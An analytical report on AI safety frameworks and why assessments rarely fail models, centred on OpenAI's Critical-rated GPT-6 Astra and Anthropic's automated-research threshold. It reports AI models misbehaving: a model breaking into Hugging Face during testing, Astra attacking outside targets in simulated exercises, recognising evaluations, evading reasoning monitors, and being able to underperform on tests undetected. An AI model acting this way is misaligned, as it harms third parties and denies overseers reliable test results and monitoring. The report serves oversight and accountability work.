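# Why AI safety assessments so rarely deliver a failing verdict

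## What an AI safety assessment decides and what failing one would mean

An AI safety assessment examines an advanced AI model, or the company that builds it, for the risk of serious harm. Assessors look mainly for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, but also for signs that a model might act against its developers' wishes. In 2023, METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed that companies publish rules on which risks they test for and what they will do about the results. These documents are called safety frameworks, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

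An assessment may end in a verdict on whether the model or the company meets a stated standard. The verdict is a failing one if the assessors conclude that it does not, whether or not anyone must then act. Few published assessments end in a failing verdict that stops or delays a release. How worrying this is depends first on what the assessors set out to decide.

### Four kinds of assessment

In most assessments, a company tests its own model. The company writes the standard, its staff see all the evidence, and its executives decide what to do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders judges the results and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. (OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging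 Face* (2026) reported.) At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, under the July 2026 version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Outsiders see what the company publishes, which is usually a system card, a report on the tests released with the model. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it argues how large the risks from its models are.

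An external evaluator is an organisation outside the company that tests the model or reviews the company's case for its safety. METR does both, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its own risk assessments, its reviews of developers' assessments and its reports on single models. Evaluators use their own judgement, but the company controls what they see. OpenAI promises outside testing only for deployments that it thinks warrant it, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic commits to an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model above a high capability threshold and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The reviewer then gets a nearly complete text, has 30 days to comment, and may criticise Anthropic publicly as long as it reveals no confidential information.

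The reviewer cannot stop anything. Anthropic's executives approve the report before the board gets it, and Anthropic sends it out within a week of giving it to the board. The public review will therefore tend to come after the decision, though Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

Scorecards grade companies instead of models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes one called the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* explains that seven experts use public material to grade nine companies on 37 indicators that the institute chose. A bad grade may embarrass a company, but nobody has to act on it, and eWeek points out that the grades do not certify how safely any single model performs.

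Government evaluators often publish measurements without a verdict. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that in 2025 models began to complete hacking tasks that normally require ten years' experience. This is a serious finding, but the report gives no pass mark for it. Any standard is the government's own, and the evidence is whatever officials can gather by testing or obtain from the company. Government evaluators are the only assessors who belong to an institution that can forbid a release by law, although the people who run the tests may not hold that power.

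### Ability, safeguards and release

It is easy to confuse three claims about a model: that it has a dangerous ability, that its safeguards are inadequate, and that the company must not release it. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use or restricting access.

OpenAI's procedure takes the three statements one at a time. Staff first run automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company requires stronger safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and decides that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to draw the ability out. If the group decides it has, staff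 write a second report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether these "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend different release conditions or stronger protections. Executives then make the decision and may accept whatever risk remains.

None of the group's options is a plain "do not release". The closest is a finding of insufficient safeguards, which is a full failing verdict but comes with a remedy. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is understandable, since a company that intends to release a model has more use for a list of repairs than for a grade. But as a result, anyone who searches the published record for the word "fail" will find fewer problems than the assessors identified.

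The same logic applies to capability thresholds across the industry. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. It also found that nine, not quite the same ones, include a commitment to hold back deployment if safeguards fall short. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since superseded, stated the rule most plainly. Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. OpenAI has two levels, "High", at which a model needs adequate safeguards before release, and "Critical", at which OpenAI is to halt further development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry when it released the model in 2025, according to a table in Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability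 Evaluations* (2025). This meant that GPT-5 needed adequate safeguards before release, not that it had failed an assessment.

A few companies have written something closer to a failing mark. Meta labelled its "high" risk level "Do not release" in the framework that METR reviewed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures it to lie.

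Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has paired each threshold with two lists, one of what the company plans to do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the second list unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. As a result, a model can now fall short of Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry without breaching its policy. The policy does require Anthropic to explain why the benefits justify the risks, and if that explanation relies heavily on the risks that competitors already impose, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve it. OpenAI reserved a similar option in 2025. It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than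 the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

### Ruling an ability out

Safeguards are required once a model has a dangerous ability, so showing that a model lacks the ability matters a great deal. A rule-out is an argument that a model lacks such an ability because it scored low enough on a test.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because a model that fails a task might still succeed with a better prompt, more training or better tools. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, was tested on finding and exploiting a common type of software flaw. It at first exploited 5% of the flaws. When a second team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could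 try repeatedly. An assessor who had ruled out the ability based on the first score would have been badly wrong. Grey and Segerie (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of research on such tests, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, also makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence.

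Some rule-outs may still have value. If the concern is misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers only need to be better than attackers at finding out what the model can do, and testers can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without refusal training. They doubt that current tests meet even this standard. The objection is harder to answer if the concern is the model's own conduct, because a model might use abilities that no tester had found.

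Sometimes the assessor does not know whether a model has crossed a threshold. The clearest published case is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), a close reading of company release documents, discusses it at length. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but could not rule it out. It therefore applied the stricter protections that the threshold would have required, and still released the model. OpenAI was in a comparable position in August 2026, when it said that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

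### What a pass is worth

A pass is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would have failed. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 models are unsafe and that all 1,000 take two tests. Both tests pass 95% of the safe models, but the lenient test passes 80% of the unsafe ones and the strict test passes 10%.

| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass (of 800) | 760 | 760 |
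| Unsafe models that pass (of 200) | 160 | 20 |
| Chance that a passing model is unsafe | 160 / 920 = 17% | 20 / 780 = about 3% |
| Share of all models that fail | 8% | 22% |

Before any test, a given model had a 20% chance of being unsafe. A pass on the lenient test lowers that chance only to 17%, which barely justifies running the test. A pass on the strict test lowers it to about 3%, though the two certificates could look identical.

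The lenient test's failing verdicts are also unreliable. Of the 80 models that fail it, 40 are safe, so a company whose model has failed can fairly object that the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. The company would have a much weaker objection under the strict test, where 180 of the 220 models that fail are unsafe.

In the last row of the table, 8% of models fail the lenient test. If only 2% of models were unsafe, about 7% would fail the strict test. Someone who knows only that failures are uncommon therefore can't tell whether the test is lax or most models are safe, and these two explanations call for opposite responses.

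Repeated testing can turn a strict test into a lenient one. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent. The chance that it fails four times in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, so it has a 76% chance of passing at least once. If the company publishes only the pass, readers will assume the model passed a test that stops 70% of unsafe models, when the whole procedure stops only 24%. In practice, the results would not be fully independent, because the same model tends to fail the same questions, so its chance of passing at least once would usually be between 30% and 76%. The same arithmetic applies to a company that consults four evaluators and quotes only the most favorable one. Companies can easily fix this problem by publishing every attempt.

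If developers find a fault, fix it and test again, the second test examines a changed model that is less likely to be unsafe. A pass is then the kind of result testing is meant to produce. From outside, however, this looks the same as retesting an unchanged model, since both can show a fail followed by a pass. In an intermediate case, developers train the model to handle the test's particular questions but leave the underlying danger in place. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know what the developers changed and whether the last test used questions the model had not seen before.

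### How rare failing verdicts are, and why they might be

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of safety verdicts. The closest thing to one is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. It covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI found 68 cases in which a model reached the EU or the UK late or not at all. It tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law, and nine to causes such as scarce computing power or missing language support. But it measured delay against the American release, so it would miss a model that a company held back everywhere on safety grounds.

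The claim that failing verdicts are rare rests on published cases, and reporters have the same limitation. When OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) could say only that this "may be the first public example" of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. Outsiders also cannot calculate how often models fail, because they do not know how many the companies have tested and quietly dropped.

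The simplest explanation for why failing verdicts are rare is that the models were safe enough. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. If that was right, a sound test of catastrophic risk would have passed them. This explanation fits the early years better than 2026, now that companies themselves place models at or near their thresholds.

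Another possible explanation is that developers fix the faults first. OpenAI starts work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal finding, so the group that rules on the safeguards may never have to consider releasing the model without them. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, which Samadi also examines, gives results from before and after the fixes. Before safeguards, the model's ability in chemistry and biology had probably reached Meta's high-risk category. After they were added, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable and released the model. If Meta had published only the second result, the public would have seen an ordinary pass. This explanation is therefore much more credible when a company publishes both results than when it only says that it fixed the faults.

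Failed models may also never reach the public record. OpenAI's promise to publish test results applies to major deployments, so it doesn't cover a model that the company tests and shelves. Publication can lag even for released models. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety documentation and had still not published any a week after promising it. Anthropic's risk reports, however, must also cover unreleased models that the company uses internally and judges to pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

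A less comfortable possibility is that the threshold for failing is set so high that few models will reach it. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and a model can do a lot of damage below that level. Vague wording has much the same effect. In the version of its framework that METR quoted, Google would accept the risk from a model that had crossed a threshold if, for example, the company judged that safeguards had reduced the risk to "an appropriate level". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' frameworks against a list of criteria, gave Amazon 25% on whether it would pause development when safeguards fall short. In the passages the paper quotes, Amazon promises only to hold back deployment.

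Assessors also depend on the company whose product they judge. In-house assessors work for it, and outside evaluators need its permission for access. Anthropic accepts that this could bias reviewers, and in its criteria for external reviewers it warns against teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. A motive to be lenient does not show that anyone acted on it, and its influence is hard to detect in a single report because a timid reviewer may write the same sentence as a satisfied one.

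The remaining suspicion is that assessors resolve doubt in the model's favour. Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 is at least partly evidence against this, since the company responded to an unclear result with stricter protections. The suspicion is more plausible where an assessor treats a low score as proof that the model lacks an ability, or where a company goes ahead without settling a question it raised itself. Dependence would make either habit more likely, and both would be harder to spot if the threshold were vague.

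## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: the highest risk rating, then release

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the most severe rating in the company's safety framework. OpenAI released the model two days later. The rating describes only what Astra can do, not whether its safeguards are good enough, so the release does not by itself mean that OpenAI ignored the rating.

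### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of ability. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI defined the two levels roughly as follows.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training to make known weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production process without people |
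| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of practically important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Automates AI research fully, or keeps progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

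A High rating requires OpenAI to protect the model against theft during development. For biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. For self-improvement, protection against theft is the only requirement. A Critical rating requires adequate safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

To work out which safeguards are adequate, staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm. For each, they pick a safeguard, choose how to measure its effectiveness and set "an efficacy threshold" for it. Their report then goes to the Safety Advisory Group.

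The group cannot block anything. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, can reject its recommendations and can decide without consulting it. OpenAI wrote in both the 2023 and 2025 versions that the group cannot "filibuster". Only the board can reverse leadership's decisions.

A clause also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones, though OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards can prevent less harm once such a system is available elsewhere. That is probably true, but if OpenAI promises only to be safer than the least careful competitor, its standard can keep falling as that competitor's does. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced Astra. It may seldom need to, since the advisory group already considers other companies' models when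 judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

### How the rule on Critical models changed

Under the first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), each model had two risk ratings, one before safeguards and one after. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower. It could continue developing a model if that rating was high, but if it was critical, OpenAI could do only work that would make the model safer.

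OpenAI included a worked example close to Astra's case. In it, staff forecast that a model will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months, once its training is finished. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards bring the risk down to high, and an outside auditor confirms the result if OpenAI can find a qualified one.

The April 2025 version does not rate models after safeguards are applied. Read literally, it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model only until OpenAI has written a Critical standard for safeguards and security, even if the model does not yet meet that standard. Another passage also requires adequate safeguards throughout the development of a Critical model. But the advisory group and leadership now judge whether those safeguards are adequate, and the safeguarded model no longer has to achieve a particular rating.

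OpenAI explained the change briefly, saying it was "flawed" to rerun the same ability tests on a model with safeguards. This objection has some merit, because a model that refuses to answer a test's questions will score low even if a patient attacker could get past its refusals. But the old rule defined failure in a way outsiders could understand. To release Astra under it, OpenAI would have had to show that testers trying their hardest could not get the safeguarded model to develop valuable exploits (working attacks) against well-protected targets by itself. It is unclear whether Astra would have passed.

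The 2025 version is stricter in one respect, because a model can reach the top rating sooner. The 2023 definition of critical cyber ability required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model will ever do. OpenAI changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems", where "hardened" means specially protected against attack.

OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already suspected of being Critical, the company still promised to "evolve" the document. Neither its confirmation of the rating nor its safety summary on release day mentions a new version, and the definition of Critical that it applied to Astra is almost word for word the one from April 2025. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on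 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a large training run before continuing it, and says that the company was still working on a framework for this.

### Four weeks from warning to release

That summer, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of its hacking ability. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's.

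On 7 August, OpenAI then published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), saying it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It paused any work on the model that did not yet meet new security rules and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for dangerous actions. It also promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

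OpenAI published its next update, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), on 18 August. Some training and testing of Astra now met the new rules, but much of the work remained on hold, as did the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Axios reported that OpenAI insisted the new measures were not only a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in.

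The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, both confirmed the Critical rating and announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Outsiders therefore had no time between the two findings to ask what safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI did not halt Astra's development after 7 August but continued any work that met the new controls, some of which it was still defining. In its defence, the halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had done so until 1 September, when stronger controls were in force. It also added safeguards as soon as it suspected that Astra might be Critical, as the framework requires. But the rule has a weakness, because if a halt begins only once the company has confirmed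 the rating, much of the development can happen first.

There was also some doubt about who was doing the assessing. The 2023 framework assigned a dedicated preparedness team to run the tests and report on them every month. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

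### How strong the evidence for the rating is

The fullest account of the tests is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI did not fully trust this score, because Astra might have seen the same flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this test, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

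OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system, told it to break into them, and supervised without offering any ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

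Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category.

OpenAI could reasonably have argued for staying at High. Its definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, its own experts had described success against two, and an outside tester had found a limit. OpenAI still chose the higher rating, so at least when judging ability, it did not give its model the benefit of the doubt.

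Some of Irregular's other results make that choice easier to defend. Astra solved nine of ten long attack exercises at least once, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved six. Astra's average success rate was 59%, which was 32 percentage points higher than Sol's.

### The safeguards and what OpenAI can no longer see

OpenAI added protections against criminals using Astra and against Astra attacking something on its own initiative. To limit misuse, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. When testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate software checks requests and answers and may catch some of what gets through. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses more.

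OpenAI also restricts how much of Astra's hacking ability the public can use. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, the general release will review code for security problems and fix them, but will not write even a demonstration attack. A small group of testers got fuller access first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to defenders through its Daybreak programme.

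To guard against the model's own misconduct, OpenAI encrypted stored copies of Astra, isolated the computers on which it runs and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. Automated systems monitor its reasoning and actions. If they detect a likely breach of an important security boundary inside OpenAI, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A similar system covers customers' use of Astra with tools.

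OpenAI regards the model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. The outside evidence for that good behaviour is weaker than the company's own. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby. Sol attacked the shortcut in about 55% of runs, and Astra never did. But when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises before release, the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. With a clearer ban on internet access, this fell to 2 of 500. The institute could not tell how much Astra's behaviour was influenced by a suspicion that the setting was fake.

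Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days of access to a near-final version of Astra. It saw little misbehaviour, but the model's reasoning often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Astra writes less of it than Sol and has more control over its content, and it can sometimes escape detection when testers tell it to try. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this decline among the most important facts about the launch. Monitors with access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning did much better, though Astra sometimes got past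 those too. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long chains of reasoning in innocent-looking text.

The decline also matters for the higher ratings that Astra did not get. OpenAI admits that it probably could not reliably catch Astra deliberately doing badly on a test. Yet it placed Astra below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement partly because of low test scores. Staff had instructed Astra to underperform in the relevant experiments, so the results are not evidence that it does so unprompted, but they make low scores a less secure basis for ruling out a higher rating.

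OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate that its models are aligned. That limit would be a failing mark for future models if OpenAI had put a number on it.

### Whether the framework worked

One good argument for the framework is that the rating led OpenAI to make sacrifices. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, withheld functions that some customers would presumably pay for, and accepted safety checks that it knew would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI also announced on 7 August that its next model might be Critical, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted a favorable assessment.

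Some of this would have happened without any rating. The two-week training pause and much of the work on isolating research computers followed the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI dates the monitoring of all Astra's tool use to its 7 August finding and attributes the strictest security rules for Astra to the same finding, so those measures are partly due to the framework.

OpenAI deserves less credit for the decision to release. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it advertised "stronger requirements for what it means to 'sufficiently minimize'" risk. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the sections on safeguards mostly did not state how much assurance OpenAI needed, and that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". His objection applies more strongly to Critical models,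 because the 2025 document gives examples of safeguards for the High level but leaves the Critical standard for later.

For each of the four biology tests it uses to look for Critical ability, OpenAI published a threshold beside Astra's score. In one, which involves predicting how changes to a virus's shell affect its assembly, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI admits that such thresholds are hard to set, but readers can at least see whether Astra reached them. For the 91.5% refusal rate, OpenAI gave only a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can't tell whether 85% would have delayed the release. Sol is also a low standard for good behaviour, given how often it went for the forbidden shortcut.

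OpenAI may well have set thresholds that it hasn't published. Under the framework, staff are supposed to set one for every safeguard, and OpenAI says its internal report on Astra's safeguards contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the weak points of a monitoring system, but not the refusal rate OpenAI required, because an attacker would learn little more from it than from the rate OpenAI published.

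The framework therefore changed how OpenAI developed and released Astra, but it probably could not have stopped the release. Within about four weeks, OpenAI set the requirements for its first Critical model, judged the model against them and announced that it had passed.

### The earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Vague wording in OpenAI's safety framework had already led to a dispute at the High level. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards the framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was unclear. The dispute also matters legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

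The text partly supports each side. Among the requirements for a model with High cyber ability, OpenAI lists safeguards against misalignment, meaning harm that the model causes on its own initiative, before "large-scale internal deployment", and it attaches no condition. But in the description of the risk beside that list, OpenAI explains that a model might get around the company's controls if it combined hacking skill with "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A strict reading requires the safeguards for every model with High cyber ability, while a lenient reading requires them only for a model that also has this autonomy.

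The strict reading is also supported by a separate table, where OpenAI writes that a model with High or Critical ability in any category requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. This is not quite conclusive, because the sentence appears in the row about long-range autonomy and could, at a stretch, be read as applying only to models with that ability.

The ambiguity predated the complaint. When Stein-Perlman summarised the rules in April 2025, he wrote that High cyber ability "probably" triggers safeguards against misalignment, and he added a footnote to that word. This supports OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear. It also means that a careful reader had spotted the problem about ten months before the release, which was ample time for OpenAI to fix the sentence.

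The strict reading would have been less demanding than it seems. One way OpenAI lets staff meet the requirement is to show, with test results, that the model cannot act autonomously enough to cause severe harm. A company confident that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability could have written up its evidence and complied. The two readings differ when the evidence is poor, because the strict one requires OpenAI to show that the model lacks this ability or protect against it, while the lenient one lets OpenAI go ahead until someone shows that the model has it.

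OpenAI's later wording is closer to the lenient reading. Astra's system card says the framework requires safeguards for internal use "given Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously", which again joins the two conditions. The choice of reading made no difference for Astra, because a Critical model needs safeguards during development on either one.

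## Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what a company must do when nobody can show whether a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic faced the same problem in 2026 with AI research, an ability for which its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold. In February Anthropic judged that its best model fell short. In August it reported that AI was speeding up its research, but not enough to meet the threshold. In November it told investors that it had met the threshold. By then it had also rewritten the threshold's definition and withdrawn a promise to pause.

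In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic explains why it thinks automated research is the risk most likely to transform the world. A government whose research suddenly sped up could gain a lasting military advantage over its rivals. If the models doing the research had dangerous goals, people might lose control of them. And if the research was on AI itself, the other risks of AI would arrive sooner. Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, as "very low".

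### Why Anthropic relied on a survey

To support this rating, Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 with an entry-level researcher at the company. This comparison was cautious, because a model that can't do a junior researcher's job can hardly do the work of the whole research staff. Anthropic also used AI research as a proxy for research in other fields, such as energy or weapons, because it understands AI research best.

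Anthropic could no longer use its tests to distinguish Opus 4.6 from an entry-level researcher. One set of tasks requires a model to improve machine-learning code and train small models. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most of these tasks, which testers call saturation. Another set contains scaled-down versions of projects Anthropic's researchers have worked on. Its designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

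The 0.6 mark is used only to rule out that a model is as good as an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 passed it, so the test could no longer rule this out, but the score does not show that the model was that good. Anthropic printed the score beside the mark and admitted that the ability was harder to rule out than it had been for earlier models.

The remaining tests gave weak support for a low rating. Opus 4.6 solved an average of about 21 of the 45 hard problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, but programming is only part of research. Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving and thought the pace had been fairly steady for about a year, but it had "low confidence" in this. So when METR reviewed this part of the report, it concluded that Anthropic's case depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

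This is likely to happen with any numerical threshold for ruling out an ability. The threshold is easy to apply while models are far below it, but it stops working when they get close, which is when people most need an answer. Companies will probably replace it with less rigorous evidence, since they would already have used a more rigorous test if they had one.

### Sixteen answers

Anthropic asked the 16 employees, all technical staff, whether three months of work on the software around Opus 4.6 would give the model a better than even chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic wrote in the February report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Staff said that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They also estimated how much more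 productive it made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so either their jobs differed enormously or some of their estimates were poor.

Anthropic gave the questions to METR, whose *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) makes the result look much less reassuring. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have published the same sentence. A 40% chance of being able to replace junior researchers within three months would be a poor basis for calling the risk very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

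Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic messaged these five directly to clarify what they had meant. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true. METR saw summaries of the exchanges and found no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure, but noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form.

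But Anthropic followed up with these five because their answers implied more risk. If some of the other 11 had also misunderstood the question, and would have given a higher answer after a similar conversation, Anthropic would not have found out. Rechecking only the worrying answers can reduce their number but not increase it. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by asking all 16 the same follow-up questions, which would not have taken long.

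One of the five never directly answered the threshold question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but still counted them among those who did not believe the model met the threshold. METR proposed the more accurate summary that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

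METR treated this miscount as a significant issue in its original review. When Anthropic agreed to correct the text, METR wrote an updated review without that complaint. METR (2026) published both versions and recommended the original. Readers can see both the error and its correction, which they usually can't when a company fixes a problem before publication.

METR also thought the survey's wording might have influenced the answers. The title mentioned ASL-4, a higher level in Anthropic's scheme of safety levels, and according to the opening line, staff's answers would help rule that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems. It was more worried about whether the respondents could judge the matter at all, because its own trials of AI's effect on programmers'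 productivity had made it doubt that people can estimate such effects accurately.

### METR's split judgement

METR agreed with Anthropic's claim of very low risk but did not think that the report adequately supported it. METR said it "would likely disagree" with the claim if it had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Other evidence persuaded METR. METR's tests of Opus 4.6 on long software tasks suggested that the model could not do research in the key fields. The public had also been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous branch of science. Some unpublished details from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, supported the same conclusion but were not enough by themselves.

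METR found several "significant" issues, which created real uncertainty about a claim but did not overturn the main conclusion. It found no "critical" issues, which would have made it disagree with that conclusion. But it said that without the outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if the answers had not satisfied it.

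So METR gave the document something close to a failing verdict but passed the model. This is a reasonable way to judge a weak argument for a true conclusion, and METR was open about it. But it is awkward for anyone who wants assessments to inform releases, because nobody has evidence from months of harmless public use when they decide whether to release a model. METR began its official review on 6 March and gave Anthropic the finished versions on 27 April, when Opus 4.6 had long been on sale. METR also had to explain that its conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model.

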